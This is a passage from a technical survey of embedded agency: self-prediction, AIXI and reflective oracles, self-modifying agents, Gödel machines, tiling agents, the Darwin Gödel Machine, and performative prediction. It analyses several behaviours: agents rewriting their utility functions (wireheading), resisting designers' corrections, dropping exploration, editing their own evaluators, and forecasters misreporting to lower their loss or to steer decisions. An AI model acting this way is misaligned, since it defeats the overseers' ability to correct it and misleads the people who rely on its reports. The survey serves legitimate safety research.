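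Suppose your probability of being a psychopath always equals your probability of pressing. If you think it 2% likely that you will press, the value of pressing under CDT is 0.02 × (−90) + 0.98 × 10 = 8, which makes you more inclined to press. If you think it 50% likely, the value is −40, which makes you less inclined. Pressing and doing nothing are equally good only at 10%, where both have a value of 0. Schwarz concludes that CDT recommends staying undecided, with a 10% inclination to press. He suggests that some process below the level of reasoning would then settle what you do, so you would fully control your state of indecision but control your movements only probabilistically.

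EDT avoids this complication. Pressing would prove that you are a psychopath, so under EDT it is worth −90, however likely you thought you were to press. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, objects to solutions like Schwarz's. He argues that nobody could be 90% confident of doing nothing while seeing no advantage in it over pressing. Schwarz replies that someone who picks one of two equally good options can be confident of taking it without preferring it.

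If Levi and Spohn are right, a deliberating agent has to leave its own choice out of its predictions. Joyce and Hájek hold that it can include the choice, but an agent following CDT that does so in a case like the button must find a probability for its choice that stays the same when it deliberates using that probability.

### Observers inside the system they measure

Predicting an act may also require information about the hardware that produces it. Thomas Breuer proved in 1995 that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. For example, a world of three bits, one of which is a measuring instrument, has eight possible states, but the instrument has only two readings. Each reading is compatible with four states of the world, which the instrument cannot tell apart.

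Breuer makes two main assumptions. First, the system must contain more than the observer, so that different states of the whole system can leave the observer in the same state. Second, what the observer's state indicates about the whole system must be consistent with the observer being in that state. The proof applies whether physics is classical or quantum. But the theorem is about distinguishing every state of the system, and an agent that only wants to know which of two bills it will take needs only one bit of information.

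David Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) considers any device that someone can set up to answer a yes-or-no question. The device can infer a quantity if, for every such question about the quantity's value, some setting guarantees the right answer. Now suppose the question is whether the device's own answer will be "no". Either answer would be wrong. Every device therefore fails to infer at least one quantity, whatever its speed or memory and whatever the laws of physics.

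Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if every setting of the first is compatible with every setting of the second. Suppose the first device reports whether the second answers "yes", and the second reports whether the first answers "no". The first is right only if their answers match, and the second is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. These results apply only to inference that is perfectly reliable for every question, so they don't prevent two agents from predicting each other correctly most of the time, or an agent from correctly predicting most of its own choices.

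### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

An agent could try to learn about itself the way it learns about everything else, by starting with many hypotheses and dropping those that fit the evidence badly. The usual guarantees for such learning assume that the true hypothesis starts with positive probability, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. AIXI, the formal ideal of a Cartesian learner, does not meet this condition in any world that contains AIXI.

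AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that keep improving and never overshoot. Its predictions average over all these environments, and a program can approximate that average in the same way. But no program of this kind can choose the best act based on these predictions. AIXI therefore does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI.

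Adding the missing agent to the list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using an example of two agents that each have a list of policies the other might follow. If the second agent's list lacks the first agent's policy, someone can add it. But that changes the second agent's beliefs, so it may choose a different policy, which the first agent's list may lack. Adding that policy may change the first agent's policy again. The process ends only at a fixed point, where each list contains the policy the other agent chooses given its own list.

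Some guarantees for AIXI hold without a grain of truth. Demski and Garrabrant note that its total prediction error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the predictor's initial weight. If that weight is 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits. However, the existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume a grain of truth. Without one, a Bayesian learner's beliefs may also swing between hypotheses forever.

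The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own acts as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyze this variant, called joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI treats acts and observations as one sequence and plans by predicting the next observation given each act. But its hypotheses don't include its own way of choosing acts, so its acts may not resemble anything it expects. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study the worst case, in which an adversary picks the acts.

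Joint AIXI's predictions can fail even in an environment that repeats each act back as the next observation. For some infinite sequence of acts, the probability it assigns to the correct observation keeps falling below a fixed value less than 1. This happens because joint AIXI's beliefs about the environment also depend on how well each hypothesis explains the acts, and no program can generate this sequence of acts.

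Joint AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 improves the result, because Joint AIXI then eventually learns to predict every deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions the adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they have not settled the question.

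They also caution that Joint AIXI would choose its own acts, so it might never produce the sequence that defeats it. Nobody has shown whether it would behave well or badly in ordinary environments. Their theorem removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every embedded version of AIXI fails.

### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to give agents consistent beliefs about each other. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. A user asks it whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. If the program always produces an output, the oracle says yes when the probability is greater than p and no when it is smaller. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle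 may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is false in both cases. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

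Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved with a fixed-point argument that such an oracle exists. No program can compute one, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructed one that a program can approximate through a series of estimates that converge on the right values, though the program can't generally tell how close its estimates are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to programs whose outputs can take more than two values.

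A version of AIXI with access to a reflective oracle can consider every environment that uses the same oracle. The oracle is enough to compute the agent's own policy, so these environments include some that contain agents like itself, which restores the grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach to embeddedness but see a serious limitation. The agent has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the theory would treat an agent that improves its own ability to compute.

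Consistent self-prediction doesn't let the agent escape the trap either. Suppose the environment uses the oracle to find which act the agent is more likely to take and rewards the other, and the agent knows this. If the agent were more likely to go up, the environment would reward going down, so the agent would do better to switch. The same reasoning applies if it were more likely to go down. The agent therefore goes up with probability exactly 0.5, and although it knows this probability, it doesn't know which act it will take. Its average reward is 0.5, the same as the coin-flipper's.

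### Predicting a universe that contains the agent

Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to agents that treat themselves as part of what they predict. Each hypothesis such an agent considers is a program for a whole universe, which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. An earlier variant, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Under the new theory, an agent's choice can be evidence about the rest of the universe. For example, if another agent probably runs similar code, the first agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too. The first agent takes this evidence into account when it chooses, as EDT recommends.

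Meulemans and colleagues give two constructions, one using a reflective oracle and the other using a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions. Those predictions average over all universes that can consult the new oracle. This makes the definition circular, so the researchers had to prove that a consistent solution exists. A universe can query the new oracle only a limited number of times per bit of output. Its agents therefore have to approximate their plans, looking further ahead and calculating more precisely over time, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can plan over an unlimited future.

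In both cases, the agent's predictions converge on the truth if the actual universe is among its hypotheses. For the predictions to be defined, the agent must also give every possible history some positive probability, including those in which it does things it would never choose to do. Meulemans and colleagues call this a grain of uncertainty. One hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition, and it removes the division by zero from the choice between the two bills.

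An agent choosing between $5 and $10 can perfectly predict what actually happens and still always take the $5. It may believe that taking the $10 would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards, and since it never takes the $10, it never learns that this is false. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response. Deliberate exploration could expose the agent's mistaken belief, but random experiments may also disable the agent.

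The theory also assumes incomputable agents, and any practical approximation of them would probably lose the grain of truth. All the agents must use the same oracle, whose answers make their predictions of one another consistent before they meet. Meulemans and colleagues want to find agents that can reach approximate agreement without this help. Their theory also leaves open how an agent that can predict itself could safely change the algorithm it uses to decide.

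## Effects on the agent's own source code

An agent can change the program that will choose its later actions. It may do this on purpose, like a robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal and patches its own code, or by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Everitt, Filan and colleagues give both examples in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and ask what an agent would do if it could change itself at every step.

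In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets either the policy or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The utility function scores each history from 0 to 1. The agent aims for a high total score, where a score received k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, with γ less than 1. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a learning algorithm follows a single policy even as its behaviour changes with experience.

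Even this agent can't adopt just any policy. In the model, a policy chooses among policies, so a set of all possible policies would have to be larger than itself. Any set the agent chooses from must therefore leave some policies out. The set could consist of all computer programs, for example, and Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal policy can always be added to it.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

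Let h be the history so far, and let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy. An action a installs u′ and π′, which may be the same as before, and leads to a longer history h′. The agent can value the action in three ways:

- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u′(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)]

E is the expected value, and V(h′, π) is the value of everything after h′ if π chooses the acts. The ignorant and realistic agents use their present utility function u throughout. The hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have at that step. For the realistic agent, V also includes the effects of later policy changes, such as π′ installing another policy.

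An ignorant agent does not consider its effects on its own code when it optimizes. It predicts the future as though its current policy will choose all its later actions, even if it changes its code now. Everitt and colleagues expect agents to be ignorant if their designers adopt the Cartesian picture. But an agent could model self-modification accurately and still be ignorant, if the formula it maximizes does not use that part of the model.

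Suppose a machine sorts parcels. Its utility function assigns 0.8 to each day of sorting and 0 to each idle day, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it sorts forever, the discounted total is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The machine will sort today regardless, but it can make one change to its code that takes effect tomorrow. It could replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to sort, and we assume it would idle. It could instead install a policy of always idling, or a better sorting method worth 0.9 a day.

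| Change to the code | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Utility function that always returns 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Policy of always idling | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Better sorting method | 8 | 8 | 8.9 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function because the new one would score every day as 1. The ignorant agent is indifferent among all four options, so it may disable itself and has no reason to adopt the better method. The realistic agent adopts the better method and avoids the other two changes, because it values each option by what would actually happen, as measured by its current utility function.

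Everitt and colleagues prove that, for the hedonistic agent, no policy has a higher value than one that always installs the constant utility function. They imagine a chess program that can install this function by submitting a command through a bug in its text interface. Afterwards, it gains nothing from playing chess and only needs to stop anyone from restoring the old function. They also prove that, for the ignorant agent, replacing one self-modification with another never changes the value of a plan, so an optimal ignorant agent may make any modification at any time.

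The theorem about the realistic agent assumes that its initial policy is optimal. Any policy it later adopts will then act as well as the initial policy would have, according to the original utility function. If the agent installed a policy that would act worse after some observation, its expected value would be strictly lower than if it had kept the initial policy, because every observation has a positive probability in the model. Installing the worse policy would therefore not be optimal. The agent may still install a policy that behaves badly in situations it will never reach, or one that behaves identically but runs faster. The theorem does not cover the better sorting method in the table, because a machine that could gain from it did not start with an optimal policy.

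The realistic agent thus keeps its goals because it counts the effects of changing its code, and a successor with a different utility function would sort fewer parcels. Its own utility function does not reward it for staying the same. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that capable agents would protect their goals for this reason, and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an early formal version. Hibbard's result shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, which have no reason either to change or to stay the same.

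Their theorem assumes that the world's response can depend on the agent's acts but not directly on its code. This condition matters for embedded agents because it excludes a Newcomb predictor that inspects the agent's program before filling the boxes. An agent facing such a predictor could gain by rewriting its policy beforehand, even if its outward behaviour stayed the same until the boxes were full.

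Keeping its goals can also be undesirable in an agent. A realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent would prefer to modify itself to stop learning. An agent that counts the effects of its code may also remove its own epsilon-exploration, because each random act lowers its expected utility, even if that exploration would have exposed a false belief about the $10 bill.

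### Small errors that grow

No real agent optimizes perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider realistic agents that fall slightly short. Their ε-optimizer chooses acts whose expected discounted value is within ε of the best available. If it can't modify itself and meets this standard in every situation, its shortfall never exceeds ε. If it can modify itself, its later policies need not meet the standard, and the expected loss at step t can be as large as

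min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most that any agent can lose, since utility is at most 1 per step. The first term grows exponentially with t because the agent discounts future utility. A loss of δ at step t is worth only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, so if the initial choice can be wrong by ε, then δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

Suppose that γ is 0.9, ε is 0.1 and a day of sorting is now worth 1, so that the best total is 10. The possible loss is 0.1 on day 1, about 0.29 on day 11, about 2.4 on day 31 and the full 10 from day 45. A machine comes close to this bound if it installs a slightly different successor each day, and the successors sort through day 44 and then idle forever. Measured from day 1, the idling loses only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so the plan is within 0.1 of the best one. Measured from day 45, it loses the full 10.

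The machine has lost almost nothing by its own initial standard. The result matters to people who care about the distant future and made the machine discount it only because long plans are hard to compute. Tětek and colleagues argue that designers would often use discounting for this reason. Heavier discounting allows a faster decline. Their bound describes the worst case, and they don't claim that every approximately rational agent will decline this way.

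Errors in what an agent knows are less dangerous than errors in how it chooses, because an error in choosing can affect the choice of its successor. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The loss doesn't grow with time, and the same holds for small errors in its beliefs about the world or in its discount rate. Such an agent never accepts a successor that looks worse by its own nearly correct standard. Knowing how large its errors are wouldn't necessarily make an agent safer, since its reasoning about them would be subject to the same errors.

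### The Gödel machine

An agent could try to avoid bad rewrites by requiring a proof that each one is good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that does this, even for rewrites of the software that searches for proofs. This design has perhaps the strongest claim of any to full self-reference.

The machine starts with a program for acting in the world, which may be mediocre, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the costs of computation, the possible environments and the utility function. It looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

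u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(keep the present program at time t₁).

When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine checks that t₁ has not passed and then carries out the rewrite. Utility accounts for the resources used in computation, including the search for proofs, so a rewrite that only saves time can qualify.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite its program for acting, its proof searcher or its axioms. It can also rewrite its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better by the old function. It can't alter what only the hardware can write, such as the clock, but it can act on the world to get better hardware. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a life of 100 years that spends the first 10 building a faster computer. In a dull environment that rewards pressing a single lever, the machine might delete its proof searcher to press the lever faster.

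The initial searcher runs candidate programs that generate proofs. It works in phases, and in phase i it runs each candidate with prior weight P for up to 2ⁱP steps if P is at least 2⁻ⁱ. If a candidate needs f steps to find a useful proof, the search takes time proportional to f/P. A candidate that needs 1,000 steps but has a weight of one in a million may therefore take on the order of a billion steps to succeed. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher with a faster one if it can prove that doing so is worthwhile, whereas Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI, which also relies on a proof search that takes a huge fixed amount of computation, can't rewrite its searcher.

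Schmidhuber's optimality theorem says that, if the axioms are consistent, carrying out a rewrite that has passed the test is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. This is because keeping the present program means continuing to search, so the value of keeping it already includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls the chosen rewrite globally optimal, and argues that the proof covers all the further rewrites that the first one makes possible.

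This property is weaker than being the best embedded program, because it only compares a rewrite with what the present searcher would go on to do. If the machine never finds a suitable proof, it keeps its original program, however poor, and Schmidhuber notes that some environments and utility functions make such proofs impossible. Consistent axioms don't guarantee good results either. They can describe a faulty memory chip as reliable, and the machine may then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

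The machine also has trouble observing itself. One part of its state records which instruction it is executing, and that part changes while the machine reads it. The machine can sometimes work out the value from its code instead, but Schmidhuber accepts that it may be unable to find some values. He responds to the limits of proof by arguing that people can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. However, engineers regularly adopt changes they have tested but can't prove to be improvements.

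### Trusting a successor

A more specific problem arises when the new program also acts on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) is about agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves, which can do the same in turn, forming a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. The most direct way to formalize such an agent runs into what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löbian obstacle.

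Suppose an agent uses a proof system T and acts only if it can prove in T that the act is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but thinks faster. Before building it, the agent must prove in T that whatever the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will do something only after proving in T that it is safe. So for every act that the successor might take, the agent needs to prove

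"if T proves that this act is safe, then it is safe."

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that an act is safe, then the act is safe" only for acts that T already proves to be safe. The agent would therefore have to check its successor's possible acts one by one, which leaves little point in building a successor that thinks faster. Adding the principle to T for every statement would make T inconsistent, because T would then prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" and so, by Löb's theorem, that 0 = 1.

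The obstacle limits how a Gödel machine can rewrite itself. If a rewrite only makes a subroutine twice as fast, the machine may be able to compare the two programs without establishing that their later proofs are trustworthy, because both would make the same decisions. A rewrite that leads to new decisions based on new proofs is harder to justify. Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. The machine can't prove this from those axioms if it is true, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

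One partial remedy is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T with an added axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈. After ten generations, the last agent uses plain T and can't approve a successor that also uses T. Each generation can prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

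An agent could instead accept any successor that acts only on proofs in T, without requiring a proof that T is right. It can often verify that a successor follows this rule. But then it treats the rule as fixed, and its successors can never adopt a better proof system. Fallenstein and Soares showed that an agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. If it can conclude that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it may not press the button itself. The successor can reason the same way about the next agent, and no agent ever presses the button.

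The obstacle depends on the agent demanding proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results of that kind.

### Rewriting by trial

Recent self-improving systems replace proof with testing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own Python code, which controls how a language model uses tools and organizes its work. The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive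 if it still runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The rewrites included finer tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure that made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best. The system did worse when the original agent made all the rewrites, which suggests that agents that were better at coding also made better rewrites.

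The improvements also raised scores with a different language model. Agents in the SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code scored 19% and the rewritten code scored 59.5%.

A Gödel machine would have rejected some of the steps that led to these results. Two of the rewrites leading to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score, but later rewrites built on the weaker agents and surpassed all their predecessors. The archive made this possible because even low-scoring agents had some chance of becoming parents. But a score on today's tasks is only indirect evidence of how good an agent's descendants will be. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to measure this more directly. It guides the search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern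 Agentic Systems* (2026).

The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed procedure that its designers wrote to turn test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the code for doing a task and the code for proposing changes, and it can rewrite either. The researchers observe that adding a separate program to improve the code that proposes changes would lead to an infinite regress, much as choosing how to choose does.

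| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and methods for doing tasks | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for deciding what to change | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents from the archive | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Language model, tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, the median of five runs. This is similar to the earlier system's gain, although the hyperagents' procedure for proposing changes was not tailored to programming. In another experiment, their score rose from 0 to 0.71 at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and from 0.06 to 0.372 at designing reward functions for training a simulated robot. The first of these gains is overstated, because the initial agent scored 0 after failing to give its answers in the required format.

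How much the editable procedure contributed depends on the comparison. When the researchers kept the original procedure for proposing changes fixed, the scores reached only 0 and 0.213. But when they adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions to the two tasks by hand, that system reached 0.59 and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. A further test gives better evidence that the hyperagents had become better at making improvements. The researchers took the code for proposing changes from earlier runs, froze it and gave it 50 rounds to produce agents that grade mathematical proofs. The original code typically produced no gain, while code from the hyperagent runs produced a substantial one. Zhang and colleagues say that this does not yet establish improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

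Neither system has to predict a rewrite's effects correctly, because the tests measure some of them afterward. This resembles a small version of Shah's algorithm outside the universe, with a few hundred tasks in place of all of history. The tests can't detect effects on anything the tasks don't measure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that rewrites that raise a benchmark score may also introduce security flaws or depart from what people want, and that the loop could amplify such faults over many generations.

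In Everitt and colleagues' model, a realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because it predicts what would happen if it changed it, whereas these systems keep their goal because they can't edit the scorer. If an agent could edit the scorer, a rewrite that gave every answer full marks would rank highest, just as the constant utility function does for the hedonistic agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its evaluation too. For safety, the earlier paper suggests exploring the opposite, a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest and that the system can't modify.

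## Effects on the agent's own beliefs

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can't edit the tests that score its agents, a forecaster can change the events that determine its score. If customers hear a forecast that their bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The forecast then counts as accurate, even if the bank would have survived without it.

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list says butter and he has bought margarine, he bought the wrong thing and should go back for butter. If the detective's list says butter when the man bought margarine, the detective should correct the list. Desires work like the shopper's list and beliefs like the detective's.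 When a belief doesn't match the world, people are supposed to change the belief.

A measure of accuracy doesn't include this rule, which Demski calls "directionality" in *Partial Agency*. Changing either the forecast or the outcome can close the gap between them, so the detective could make his record accurate by secretly swapping the margarine for butter.

### Forecasts that change the odds

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if making it can change what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest driving route, which becomes false when many drivers follow it and block the road. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines two ways in which a predictive model can be best when the world reacts to it. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes once people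 act on the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on outcome z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*),

and performatively optimal if

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A stable model has the lowest loss in the world it produces, with that world held fixed. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged in the world it would itself produce. This is the same as the difference between U(x′, x) and U(x′, x′) in the market with two firms.

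Suppose that a forecaster announces the probability p of a petrol shortage next week. Drivers who hear a high number fill their tanks, so the announcement makes the actual probability q = 0.3 + 0.5p. The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if there is a shortage and 0 if there isn't. The expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the error in the forecast. The second is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecast is exactly right, and it is largest when q is 0.5. If the forecaster couldn't affect q, only the first term would depend on p, and the best announcement would be q.

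The stable forecast solves p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6. The shortage then has probability 0.6, and the expected loss is 0.24. Substituting 0.3 + 0.5p for q in the expected loss gives 0.3 − 0.1p, because the squares cancel. This loss falls as p rises, so the optimal forecast is p = 1.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
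| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A forecaster that optimizes through both channels therefore announces that a shortage is certain, even though it knows the probability is only 0.8. The false announcement adds 0.04 of error but reduces uncertainty by 0.08, because it makes shortages more common and so easier to predict.

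The forecaster loses this advantage if it keeps adjusting to the last response it saw. If it first announced 1, it would move to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and converge on 0.6, much as the two firms fell back to producing 4 each. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the world doesn't react too strongly to the model's predictions. Otherwise the forecaster may never settle. For example, if announcing p made the probability 1 − p, a forecaster that started at 0.2 would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although 0.5 is stable because announcing it would make the probability 0.5.

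Perdomo and colleagues also give conditions under which stable and optimal models are close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that a stable model can be far from optimal. The distance depends on how much influence the forecast has. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies events whose probability moves a fraction α of the way from a baseline towards the forecast. The petrol example has a baseline of 0.6 and an α of 0.5. If α were 0.2, the best announcement would be about 0.63 and the actual probability about 0.61, so the exaggeration would be slight. With a baseline below 0.5, the forecaster would gain by announcing too low a number. Squared error rewards the forecaster for making shortages more predictable, whether they become more or less likely.

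This incentive requires no foresight, because the forecaster gains on the same forecast that it distorts. Wei Dai made the related point, in the comments on *Partial Agency*, that a system minimizing only its present loss might do so by overwriting the memory that holds the right answer. Demski agreed that short-sightedness isn't quite enough to make a system fit its beliefs to the world, though he thought it helps a lot.

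### Several accurate forecasts

Only one forecast of the petrol shortage is accurate. In other cases several are, and a forecaster can influence events by choosing among them without ever being wrong. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces p, the probability of a run becomes

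p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are fixed points, so each is accurate once readers have reacted to it. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster that had to be accurate and minimized expected squared error would avoid 0.6 but would be indifferent between 0.1, where the bank probably survives, and 0.9, where it probably collapses. Other scoring rules could favour 0.9.

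If the forecaster doesn't have to be accurate, scoring it by squared error gives it a reason to cause the run. Announcing that the run is certain makes the probability of a run 0.946 and the expected loss 0.054, which is lower than for any other announcement.

A forecaster that repeatedly adjusts to the last response has no preference among the accurate forecasts, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. It moves to 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and to 0.9 if it starts above. It can therefore cause a run without aiming at one, because its forecasts affect the outcome even if it ignores that effect.

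### Removing the incentive to mislead

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster that can't influence the event gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. Squared error has this property, but it fails in the petrol example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there is a world where exactly one forecast is accurate but some inaccurate forecast scores better. If the world's reaction to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts that call an outcome certain or impossible.

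Proper scoring rules also limit how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. With two outcomes and squared error, the forecast can differ from the actual probability by at most half the strength of its influence. In the petrol example the influence is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2. A designer who knows a bound on the influence can choose other rules that make the limit as small as they like. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

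Penalties for misreporting don't fully solve the problem either. Suppose an auditor fines the petrol forecaster (k/2)(p − 0.6)² on average. By Chan's formula, the forecaster's best announcement is then 0.6 + 0.1/k, which is 0.7 if k is 1 and 0.61 if k is 10. The best announcement never reaches 0.6, however large the fine. Paying the forecaster a fixed amount and fining it for misreporting does work, because its score no longer improves when the event becomes easier to predict. But the auditor must be able to recognize a misreport, and Chan doesn't know how to impose such a fine on software.

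*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) removes the reward for predictability from the score. The method splits the squared error into the two terms used above, estimates the uncertainty from the outcomes, and subtracts it. In the petrol example, the expected loss becomes 0 for announcing 0.6 and 0.04 for announcing 1, so the accurate forecast scores better. The estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast, for example from several similar towns that heard the same announcement. The method also requires that an accurate forecast exists.

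Sometimes no forecast comes true once it is announced. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads the government to impose distancing, which prevents them. If the forecast is for few cases, the government does nothing and cases rise. The forecaster can still be right by making two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. This works if the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision, because it then can't change how many cases follow from each decision.

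But the forecaster can now steer the decision. Suppose one treatment succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and a doctor picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecasts are honest, the doctor picks the first treatment and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first treatment a 20% chance, the doctor picks the second and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody tries the first treatment, so the false forecast is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't generally prevent this.

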